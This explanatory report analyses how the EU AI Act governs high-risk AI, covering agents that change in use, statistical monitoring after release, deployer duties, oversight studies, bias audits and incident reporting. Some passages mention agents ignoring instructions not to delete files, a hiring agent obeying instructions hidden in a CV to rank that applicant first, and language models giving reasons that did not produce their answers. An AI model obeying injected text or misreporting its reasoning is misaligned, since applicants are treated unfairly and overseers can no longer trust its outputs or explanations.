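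Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in an agent's behaviour. Choosing among documented tools is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and tested it. Updating the model's weights after release may be a substantial modification. The hardest cases arise when an agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or its memory gradually changes how it works. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They recommend that providers save versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, and compare its behaviour with what they originally assessed.

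The word "untraceable" limits the conclusion, which doesn't rule out agents in general. The conclusion is also early, because the paper dates from April 2026 and treats the requirements as already binding, but they will apply to hiring agents only from December 2027. Nannini and colleagues also worry that EU product law requires a new assessment only when a modified product is supplied again, which doesn't happen when an agent changes while in use. Article 43(4) largely resolves this, because it covers systems that stay with their current deployer. It is still uncertain whether slowly accumulating memories count as a "change to an AI system" and, if so, on which day the change became substantial.

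### Would a narrow purpose solve the problem?

A more optimistic view is that agents strain the Act mainly when providers refuse to say what the agents are for. Nannini and colleagues themselves advise makers of general agent platforms either to exclude uses such as hiring and credit, by contract and by technical means, or to design for the strictest rules likely to apply. A provider could sell an agent only for ranking cashier applications, let it read only the application folder and do nothing else, and erase its memory after each vacancy. The user could no longer set the agent's purpose, and there would be few tools and little memory to test. If a supermarket connected the agent to its email system and let it send rejections, the supermarket would be responsible for that change.

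This would work well for many business agents, as long as the limits are technical. If a prompt tells an agent not to delete files, the agent may ignore it or an attacker may override it. If the agent's connection to the folder has no delete function, the agent can't use that connection to delete anything. Nannini and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction because it works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

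But even a narrowly limited agent may rank the same applicant differently from one run to the next, and its supplier may still replace the underlying model. An agent can also do harm with permissions it legitimately has, for instance by following instructions hidden in a CV and moving that applicant to the top of the list. Nor does a narrow purpose help companies whose product is an assistant that can do almost any office task. They can exclude hiring in their terms and try to block it, but to block it they would have to recognise a hiring task even when a user describes it as tidying up a folder of documents.

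## Can monitoring after release detect that a system has got worse?

Monitoring can detect a large deterioration within weeks if the outcome of each case is known soon afterwards. A small deterioration can take most of a year to confirm, and one that affects only a small group of patients can take several years. The provider may miss a deterioration if nobody learns the outcomes. When people act on a prediction and prevent the predicted event, the system may appear to have got worse when it hasn't. The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems but lets them choose the method.

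### The duty to monitor

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the requirements it met before sale. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which should cover cases like a hospital ward alarm whose thresholds depend on another company's risk estimates. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces, so providers of police systems may know little about how their systems perform in use.

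The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Under the original Act, the Commission had to prescribe a binding template by 2 February 2026. The July amendment requires only guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. According to Recital 41, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the template is voluntary, which lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. Makers of medical devices and other Section A products can add the necessary elements to their existing monitoring plans if the protection is equivalent.

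This flexibility leaves much open in medicine. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, US and European authorities stress the importance of monitoring but don't specify how to detect a fall in performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

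### What a usable plan contains

A plan that promises to "review performance regularly" commits the provider to very little. A usable plan states what the provider measures, where the data come from, which result triggers action and who must act. For a sepsis alert, it might include these entries (the thresholds are invented):

| Measure | Data source | Alarm | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases missed | Review of all sepsis patients' records, flagged or not | A running test score reaches 20 | The provider's safety lead and the hospital's medical director |
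| The same for patients over 80 | The same records, pooled across hospitals | A separate score reaches 20 | The provider's safety lead |
| Missing or late readings | The system's logs | More than 5% of inputs in a day | The hospital's IT team, the same day |
| Share of patients flagged | The system's logs | Outside 6–10% for two weeks | The provider's data team |

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also suggests tracking how often staff override the system and how quickly they respond to it.

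A threshold can be more precise than the test data can support. *AEGIS*, a proposed scheme for governing medical AI after sale, tests successive versions of a sepsis model on a fixed set of 4,067 patients. It rejects a version with sensitivity below 65% and sends one between 65% and 66% to clinicians for review. But measuring sensitivity to within one percentage point would take more than 8,000 patients with sepsis, so chance could easily determine whether a version is reviewed or rejected. A fixed test set also can't detect changes in the world, because an unchanged model gives the same answers on it every time. AEGIS therefore tracks the incoming data separately.

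### Three kinds of change

Dolin and colleagues distinguish three ways the data can change after release. Here x stands for the inputs, such as a patient's temperature and blood pressure, and y for the outcome, sepsis or no sepsis.

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs P(x) change, but the same readings still mean the same risk, so P(y | x) doesn't. For example, a hospital starts admitting more elderly patients. The provider can detect this without knowing any outcomes, by comparing recent inputs with those from the original test.
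- **Label shift.** The frequency of the outcome P(y) changes, but patients who have the condition look the same as before, so P(x | y) doesn't change. Flu becomes more common every winter, for example. The provider can detect this by counting confirmed cases.
- **Concept drift.** The same readings come to mean a different risk, so P(y | x) changes. If a ward begins to give most patients a drug that lowers fever, a normal temperature becomes less reassuring. To detect this, the provider needs inputs and outcomes for the same patients.

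Real changes are rarely this simple. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, note that an epidemic can change both how common a disease is and, through mutations, its symptoms. They also argue that a monitoring alarm should depend on whether a shift does harm. If the alert was trained on enough elderly patients, admitting more of them may not make the alert perform worse.

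Large samples make this problem worse. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to compare inputs, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 100,000 readings in each sample, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant. If a hospital raised an alarm for every significant difference, its staff would soon start ignoring the alarms.

### What happened to systems in use

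*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million patients. The score predicts who will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days, and several offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. The share of these high-risk patients who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The researchers estimate that there were 18,288 additional false positives over this period. The overall share of correct classifications was 89.9% in both years, so it did not reveal the change.

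Most of this fall is label shift. The outcome dropped from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, mainly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The score identified about 48% of the patients with an event in both years. If that share had stayed exactly the same, the rarer outcome alone would have reduced the 18.3% to about 14.4%. The score was hardly any worse at picking out patients at risk, but a flagged patient was less likely to have an event. Staff who offered extra care to everyone in the top 10% would have given more of it to people who didn't need it.

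*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) found more serious deterioration in four systems at a large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of the study. The table gives each system's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, and its calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted risks are the right size. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

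| System | Outcomes known after | AUROC: before release, first six months, later | Calibration slope: same periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 1–4 weeks | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

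The sepsis system's calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while its AUROC had barely changed. A provider that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late, even though poor calibration affects the alerts nurses respond to, which are triggered when the predicted risk crosses a fixed threshold. The system for scans was an exception, because its AUROC fell markedly early on.

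Worse calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients' demographics. This is plausible, because a model that doesn't receive the latest blood test has less information. The association doesn't prove cause, since the data come from four systems in one organisation and much else changed over the same months.

### A test for a rising miss rate

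Suppose a sepsis alert missed 5% of cases when its maker tested it, and a hospital suspects that the rate has risen to 8%. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm is acceptable to run once, but repeating it every month on new data for two years would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴).

A sequential test avoids this problem. Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. The hospital starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every confirmed case of sepsis:

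- If the alert missed the case, multiply the score by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6.
- If the alert caught the case, multiply the score by 0.92/0.95 ≈ 0.968.

The score measures how much better the results fit a miss rate of 8% than one of 5%. Eight misses in 100 cases give a score of about 2.2, and five misses give about 0.5. The hospital raises the alarm when the score reaches 20.

This threshold limits false alarms because the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the miss rate is still 5%, the next case leaves the score unchanged on average:

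0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 ≈ 1

A gambler who starts with €1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who planned to stop at €20 would end with more than €1 on average, and the bets would not be fair. The general rule is Ville's inequality, which *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) applies to a broader class of tests. The hospital can therefore check the score after every case indefinitely, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

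If the miss rate really is 8%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by this amount per case:

0.08 × ln(1.6) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.95) ≈ 0.0081

The alarm sounds when the logarithm of the score reaches ln(20), or about 3.0. At an average rise of 0.0081 per case, that takes about 370 cases. The true average is slightly higher because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. A hospital with ten confirmed cases a week would need about 37 weeks, during which the alert would miss about 11 more patients than at a 5% miss rate. Detection times vary widely, and in about one run in ten the hospital would need more than 750 cases.

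The same test is much faster if the alert has become much worse:

| True miss rate | Average cases before the alarm | Time at ten cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | In over half of runs, no alarm ever | – |
| 8% | 370 | 37 weeks |
| 10% | 165 | 17 weeks |
| 20% | 44 | About 4 weeks |

deVadoss found a similar pattern in a simulation of a different sequential monitor. When the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised the alarm in every run, after 55 cases on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, the monitor detected it within 1,000 cases in just 45% of runs.

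### Small groups, many hospitals and late changes

If patients over 80 account for one confirmed case a week, detecting the same rise among them takes about 370 weeks, or seven years. The provider can shorten the wait by pooling data from several hospitals. Ten such hospitals together have 100 cases a week, enough to detect a general rise from 5% to 8% in under four weeks. No single hospital has all the data, which is a good reason for the Act to give the main monitoring duty to the provider. But pooling can hide a local fault. If the miss rate rises to 8% in only one of the ten hospitals, the pooled rate rises to 5.3%, and the test will probably never detect it. The provider therefore needs both a pooled score and a score for each hospital, with higher thresholds if it wants to limit the total number of false alarms.

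The simple test also becomes slower if the alert works well at first. After a good year, the score will typically have fallen to about 0.03. A rise in the miss rate would then take around 820 cases to detect, because the score must first recover from that fall. A common remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but then the 5% limit no longer holds. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, explain the alternative guarantee for tests that restart. If the alarm is set at a score of A, the average time before a false alarm is at least A cases. To guarantee an average of at least 1,000 cases, or nearly two years, the hospital would set the alarm at 1,000. It would then need about 850 cases to detect the rise to 8%. The guarantee is cautious, so a provider can usually choose a lower threshold if it simulates its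 test first.

The 5% starting point is also uncertain. If the maker measured it on 400 sepsis cases, the true rate could be from about 3% to 7%. If it is 7%, the simple test might well raise an alarm even though nothing has changed since release. Podkopaev and Ramdas account for this by comparing a cautious low estimate of the current error rate with a cautious high estimate of the original one, plus whatever increase the provider will tolerate. Their method doesn't require the provider to guess the new error rate in advance, and it works even if performance drifts gradually. However, a rise from 5% to 8% would be very hard to confirm when the original rate could have been as high as 7%. A larger test before sale therefore makes later monitoring more sensitive.

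### Outcomes that come late, or never

A two-week delay matters little in a sequential test that takes 37 weeks, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's version of the test accepts outcomes that arrive late and in batches. The delay matters more after a sudden failure, such as a software update that stops blood results from reaching the alert, because the alert could then work badly for two weeks before the first confirmed outcomes arrive.

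Outcomes that are never recorded are a worse problem than outcomes recorded late. The hospital can count a missed case only if somebody discovers that an unflagged patient had sepsis. If doctors come to rely on the alert and stop looking for sepsis in other patients, the recorded miss rate falls while the real one rises. Even a careful count depends on how sepsis is defined. Wong and colleagues, who tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, note that the standard criteria they used to identify cases don't fully match the judgement of doctors who review the records.

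The supermarket almost never learns whether the applicants its CV tool rejects were suitable. Recruiters can label a random sample of them, but this is slow. Version A of the tool missed 40 suitable applicants among the 1,400 applications it rejected, so recruiters who checked 100 rejections would find about three suitable applicants. The supermarket could also interview a few low-ranked applicants at random. The interviews would take some of the recruiters' time but harm nobody, and they would give better information than labels based on CVs alone.

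### When the alert prevents what it predicts

A sepsis alert is meant to change what happens to patients, and this distorts the data its provider uses to monitor it. Suppose that 100 patients are about to develop sepsis. The alert catches 95 of them, as it did in the original test. Doctors treat the 95 early and prevent sepsis in 38. The hospital then records 62 cases, of which the alert missed five, so the recorded miss rate is 8% instead of 5%. The sequential test would probably raise the alarm eventually because successful treatment removes detected cases from the record, even though the alert works as well as ever.

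The 38 patients whose sepsis was prevented also count as false alarms. If the provider retrained the model on their records, the model would learn that similar patients are at low risk and might stop flagging them. An alert can also look better than it is if it prompts the antibiotic orders that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis, as could have happened in the study of Epic's second model.

Providers can reduce the problem by recording which treatments followed each alert and how ill the patient was beforehand. At a new hospital, they can first run the system silently, calculating risks without showing them to anyone. This gives them data that the alerts haven't influenced, but only until the hospital starts using the alerts. After that, the most reliable check would be to withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, which is very hard to justify when a delay in treatment could kill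 them. deVadoss says his audit scheme doesn't solve the problem of systems that change the situations they face.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

Several methods estimate a system's performance when outcomes are not yet known or never will be. The simplest uses the model's predicted probabilities. If the alert flags 100 patients with an average predicted risk of 20%, about 20 of them should develop sepsis. This works only while the predicted risks are well calibrated. In Kopanitsa's study, calibration usually deteriorated first, so the estimate would have become unreliable just when the hospital needed it.

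*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model, trained to predict the deployed model's errors. A sequential test tracks how many new cases have a high predicted error and raises an alarm if the number increases significantly. In its experiments, the method detected several kinds of harmful shift and kept false alarms under control. It can work well if a hospital starts to admit more patients of a type for whom the hospital's alert system was always weak, because the second model was trained on such errors.

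Monitoring that uses only a system's inputs can't reliably detect concept drift, which is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a new strain of bacteria makes patients seriously ill while their temperature and blood tests look the same as those of last year's healthy patients. Any method based only on these inputs would give the same estimate in both years. Such methods rely on the assumption that there is no concept drift, and Dolin and colleagues point out that in practice one usually can't verify this without an explicit test.

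Verifying a small number of outcomes helps monitoring a great deal. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents one of a family of methods that use a few verified results to correct many automated predictions. Suppose a second model estimates that the monitored system's miss rate across a hospital is 6%. Doctors review a random sample of records and find a miss rate of 9%, but the second model's estimate for those same records was 6.5%. Adding the 2.5-point difference to the hospital-wide estimate gives a corrected miss rate of 8.5%. If the second model is poor, the corrected estimate is less precise but not systematically wrong, as long as the sample is random and the doctors judge it correctly.

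Hospitals can monitor for missing and late inputs, a cruder signal that doesn't require outcome data. It doesn't show how many patients the alert misses, but a hospital can see it the same day and repair the data feed without waiting for statistical proof. For sudden technical faults, this is probably the most useful kind of monitoring for its cost.

### After the alarm

An alarm doesn't show what caused the deterioration or what to do about it. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks but not the model behind them. It wouldn't have helped the veterans' score, because offices flag the top 10% however high or low the predicted risks are. Unplanned retraining may require a new conformity assessment.

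Switching the system off can also do harm. In deVadoss's simulation of the jump to 20%, handing cases over to a fallback after the alarm cut failures from about 220 to 41 per run. But if the fallback did harm equivalent to more than 0.19 of a failure for each case it handled, the total loss was higher than with no intervention. A hospital that considers switching off a sepsis alert with an 8% miss rate therefore needs to know how many cases its nurses would miss without it.

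## What must deployers do, and what happens when a system causes harm?

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of a high-risk AI system, and report it if it turns out to be dangerous. If the system causes serious harm, the provider must report this within 15 days at most, investigate the cause and correct the fault. Most of these duties will not apply in practice until December 2027 or August 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work in the EU. Experience with similar duties elsewhere is mixed. People who oversee AI often accept its mistakes, and reporting schemes reveal sudden accidents much better than gradual harm.

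### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 of the AI Act contains most of the deployer's duties. For a supermarket that uses the CV tool, they mean roughly this:

| Duty | In the supermarket |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Rank only cashier applications, with a shortlist cut-off that the provider has tested |
| Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Choose recruiters who know the tool's weak spots and have the time and permission to overrule it |
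| Keep input data relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls them | Send complete applications, not just the first page of each CV |
| Monitor the system and inform the provider of problems | Tell the provider if suitable applicants keep turning up among the rejections |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Store scores, ranks and recruiters' decisions |
| Inform workers and affected people | Tell applicants that a high-risk AI system helps to select them, and tell staff and their representatives before using such a system on employees |

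Deployers must stop using a system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions.

The duty to inform affected people covers only Annex III systems, so Article 26 doesn't require a hospital to tell patients about a sepsis alert that counts as high-risk because of medical-device law. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. A hospital could need about 37 weeks to detect a modest rise in a sepsis alert's miss rate, and by then it could lawfully have deleted the first records, unless another law required it to keep them. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which is a good argument for keeping logs longer.

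The European Union's July 2026 amendment weakened a related duty that applies to all AI systems. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent oversight of high-risk systems, and the amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on that article.

### Who must assess the effect on fundamental rights?

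Some deployers must assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* imposes this duty on public bodies and on private companies that provide public services, for all Annex III systems except those in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. *EU AI Act unpacked #6*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the duty also covers deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

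A supermarket chain is in neither group, so it can use the CV tool without an Article 27 assessment, but a city council that uses the same tool to hire cashiers for its swimming pools needs one. A public hospital doesn't need one for its sepsis alert, because Article 27 covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III. It would need one for software that orders the queue in its emergency department.

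The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Under the July amendment, the deployer can refer to or copy parts of its data protection impact assessment, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire to simplify the work.

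Article 27 doesn't specify which risks are too great to accept, and the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment before use begins. The Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover covers Article 26 but not Article 27, so penalties for skipping the assessment depend largely on national law.

### Do overseers catch the machine's mistakes?

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

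Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller effect the same year among 457 US hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73% of the time without AI. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they used a model built to be biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

Hiring may be worse, because there is often no correct answer to check against. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose between equally qualified candidates of different races. They chose each group about equally often when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time.

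No real patients or vacancies were at stake in these experiments, and people may take more care when their decisions count. But 30% of the suggestions the radiologists saw were wrong, which gave them much more reason to stay alert than a real overseer has when a system errs once in a hundred cases.

Human oversight can still help. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A deployer therefore can't assume that adding a reviewer makes an accurate system safer. It has to test the reviewer and the system together, including on cases where the system's output is wrong, which Article 26 doesn't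 require.

### How many hospitals check models on their own patients?

Article 26 doesn't explicitly require deployers to test the system locally. Epic's sepsis model, whose alert thresholds did not transfer between hospitals, suggests that it should.

US hospitals have had this choice for years. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, mostly supplied by the maker of their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% for bias. About two in five were therefore relying on accuracy tests done elsewhere.

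These figures may be too high because the hospitals reported on themselves. A hospital could answer yes after a full validation or after a brief look at a few dozen patients. A federal report on the following year's survey gave higher shares, roughly four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias, so practice seems to be improving. But the hospitals that don't check tend to have less money and fewer specialists, and a legal duty alone would not give them enough sepsis cases for a precise test.

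### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required deployers to have their tools tested since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results online and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. US authorities have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum. The law also doesn't require testing by age, so an audit would miss the supermarket tool's weakness with applicants over 50.

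For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

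This doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said it did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is simply not covered by it.

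Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer, so an employer may see a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day as the smaller risk.

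The State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

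The AI Act avoids New York's first weakness because it classifies a hiring tool as high-risk by its intended purpose, however little weight the employer says it gives to the ranking. But private employers don't have to register that they use a high-risk system, and Article 26 doesn't require them to publish anything. An authority that wanted to inspect these employers would first have to get a customer list from each provider.

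### A serious incident, step by step

Suppose a hospital uses software to order the queue in its emergency department. After an update, the software moves patients with incomplete records to the back, and a man with internal bleeding dies while waiting. The hospital must immediately inform the provider and then the market surveillance authority.

The provider must first decide whether the death is a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because indirect harm counts, the provider can't escape the duty by pointing out that a nurse could have called the man in earlier.

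The deadlines in *Article 73* depend on the harm:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement that harms people in several countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are maximum periods, and the provider must report immediately once it establishes that the system caused the harm or was reasonably likely to have caused it. In the case of a death, it must report as soon as it suspects this. The period can run from the day the deployer became aware, so a hospital that spends a week on an internal review may leave the provider only three days. If facts are missing, the provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

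The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Even a routine software update can destroy evidence, so the provider should save the model's weights, the settings, the logs and the dead man's input data, and run its experiments on a copy. The rule need not delay an urgent repair, because the provider can send a short first report before it changes anything.

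Corrective action can be as mild as restoring the previous version. A withdrawal stops further sales of the system. A recall removes it from deployers who already have it, which for software can mean disabling it remotely. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. EU product-safety law requires it to order a withdrawal or recall if the risk is serious and no other measure would eliminate that risk. Before ordering either, the authority should check that other hospitals still have the staff to manage the queue by hand.

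If the man had died because a sepsis alert failed, most of this would fall under other rules. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, and medical-device law has its own reporting rules, also with deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days. Article 73 is limited in the same way for Annex III providers that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Providers supervised by the AI Office report to it, and it passes the information to the country where the provider or its representative is based, even if the harm occurred elsewhere. Other reports go to the country where the harm occurred.

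The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the July 2026 amendment, says the final version had not appeared. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that under the draft a malfunction can be a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. A malfunction is reportable only if one of the listed harms follows.

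### Recalls and incident reports in US medicine

US makers of medical devices have long had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls, which affected 60 of the devices. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A US recall is often just a correction, such as a software update, so the 60 devices were not necessarily taken out of use. The early timing suggests that better testing before sale would have caught some of the faults.

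Individual incident reports are harder to interpret. Boris Babic and colleagues found 943 reports linked to AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of products. The other devices may have been safe or little used, or nobody may have recognised their failures. Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices in 2024 and judged that 108 of the events might have been related to the AI. Another 148 reports contained too little information to tell.

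David Lyell and colleagues examined 266 reports in 2023. Only 7% described problems with how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as faults in the device itself. This somewhat supports giving deployers duties of their own.

### Crash reports and the Cruise case

Since June 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at the time or within the 30 seconds before, whether or not the system was to blame. A company therefore can't avoid reporting a crash by deciding that another driver caused it, as an AI provider might be tempted to do under Article 73. The original order required companies to report a serious crash within one day and update the report after ten. In June 2025, NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days.

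A company can still leave important facts out of an incident report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) under the car. Cruise's first report to NHTSA, filed the next day, described the collision but not the dragging. Its ten-day report also omitted the dragging, although many employees knew about it by then.

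California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November. In 2024 it paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a criminal fine of $500,000 after admitting that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

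The Cruise case shows both the value of incident reporting and its limits. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a similar injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for most test programmes to find, but a single crash exposed it. The authorities needed the car's own video to learn what had happened, so a duty to preserve the raw data matters at least as much as a short reporting deadline.

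### Harm that nobody reports

People can report only what they notice. US government inspectors estimated in 2012 that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured 14% of the harm to patients in the federal Medicare programme, mostly because staff didn't regard the other events as reportable. A silent failure, such as a missed sepsis case, is especially easy to overlook.

Even complete incident reports would not give a failure rate without a count of uses. A device with 5 reports from 10,000 patients fails 25 times as often as one with 20 reports from a million, but it has fewer incidents on a list. Neither Article 73 nor the FDA's reporting system routinely supplies the number of patients. Among robotaxi companies, only Waymo publishes the equivalent figure, its mileage.

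A slow rise in wrongful rejections may never produce a report. The supermarket's CV tool missed 40 of 400 suitable applicants in its original test. If that figure rose to 60 over two years, the shortlist would contain 340 suitable people and 240 unsuitable ones. The suitable share would fall only from 60% to 59%, and no recruiter would notice. The 20 additional people wrongly rejected would get the same email as everyone else who was rejected. If one of them asked for an explanation of their rejection, it would not show that the rate of wrongful rejections had risen.

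If the extra errors fall evenly on all groups, they probably breach no fundamental-rights law, and Article 73 doesn't apply, however many people lose out. If they fall mainly on older applicants, they may be unlawful discrimination and therefore a serious incident. The discrimination is visible only as a difference between two percentages, so the provider isn't aware of it until someone calculates them. For ethnicity or disability, the July amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems to process the sensitive data needed for this calculation, under strict conditions, but states that they don't have to.

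At Michigan's unemployment agency, such errors continued for almost two years. From 2013 to 2015, the agency used software based on fixed rules, not machine learning, to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and overturned 93%. Each person had received a separate letter, and many had appealed, but their individual complaints did not stop the system.

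Early warning is one purpose of incident reporting under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). When a system rejects applicants, that warning has to come from the provider's routine statistical monitoring, or from an authority that asks for the logs and has recruiters label a sample of the rejected applications.

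## Can a learned model's decision be explained faithfully?

A learned model's decision can be explained faithfully only in part. Anyone who can run a model can find out whether a higher income would have changed its decision on a loan. But there is no single correct way to say how much of a refusal was due to income and how much to debt, because the shares depend on the comparison one makes. Language models can write out reasons for their answers, but tests often show that something else produced the answer.

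### Three questions behind one word

People use the word "explanation" for answers to three different questions:

- **How does the system work in general?** "The model scores income, debt and payment history, and refuses the riskiest fifth of applicants."
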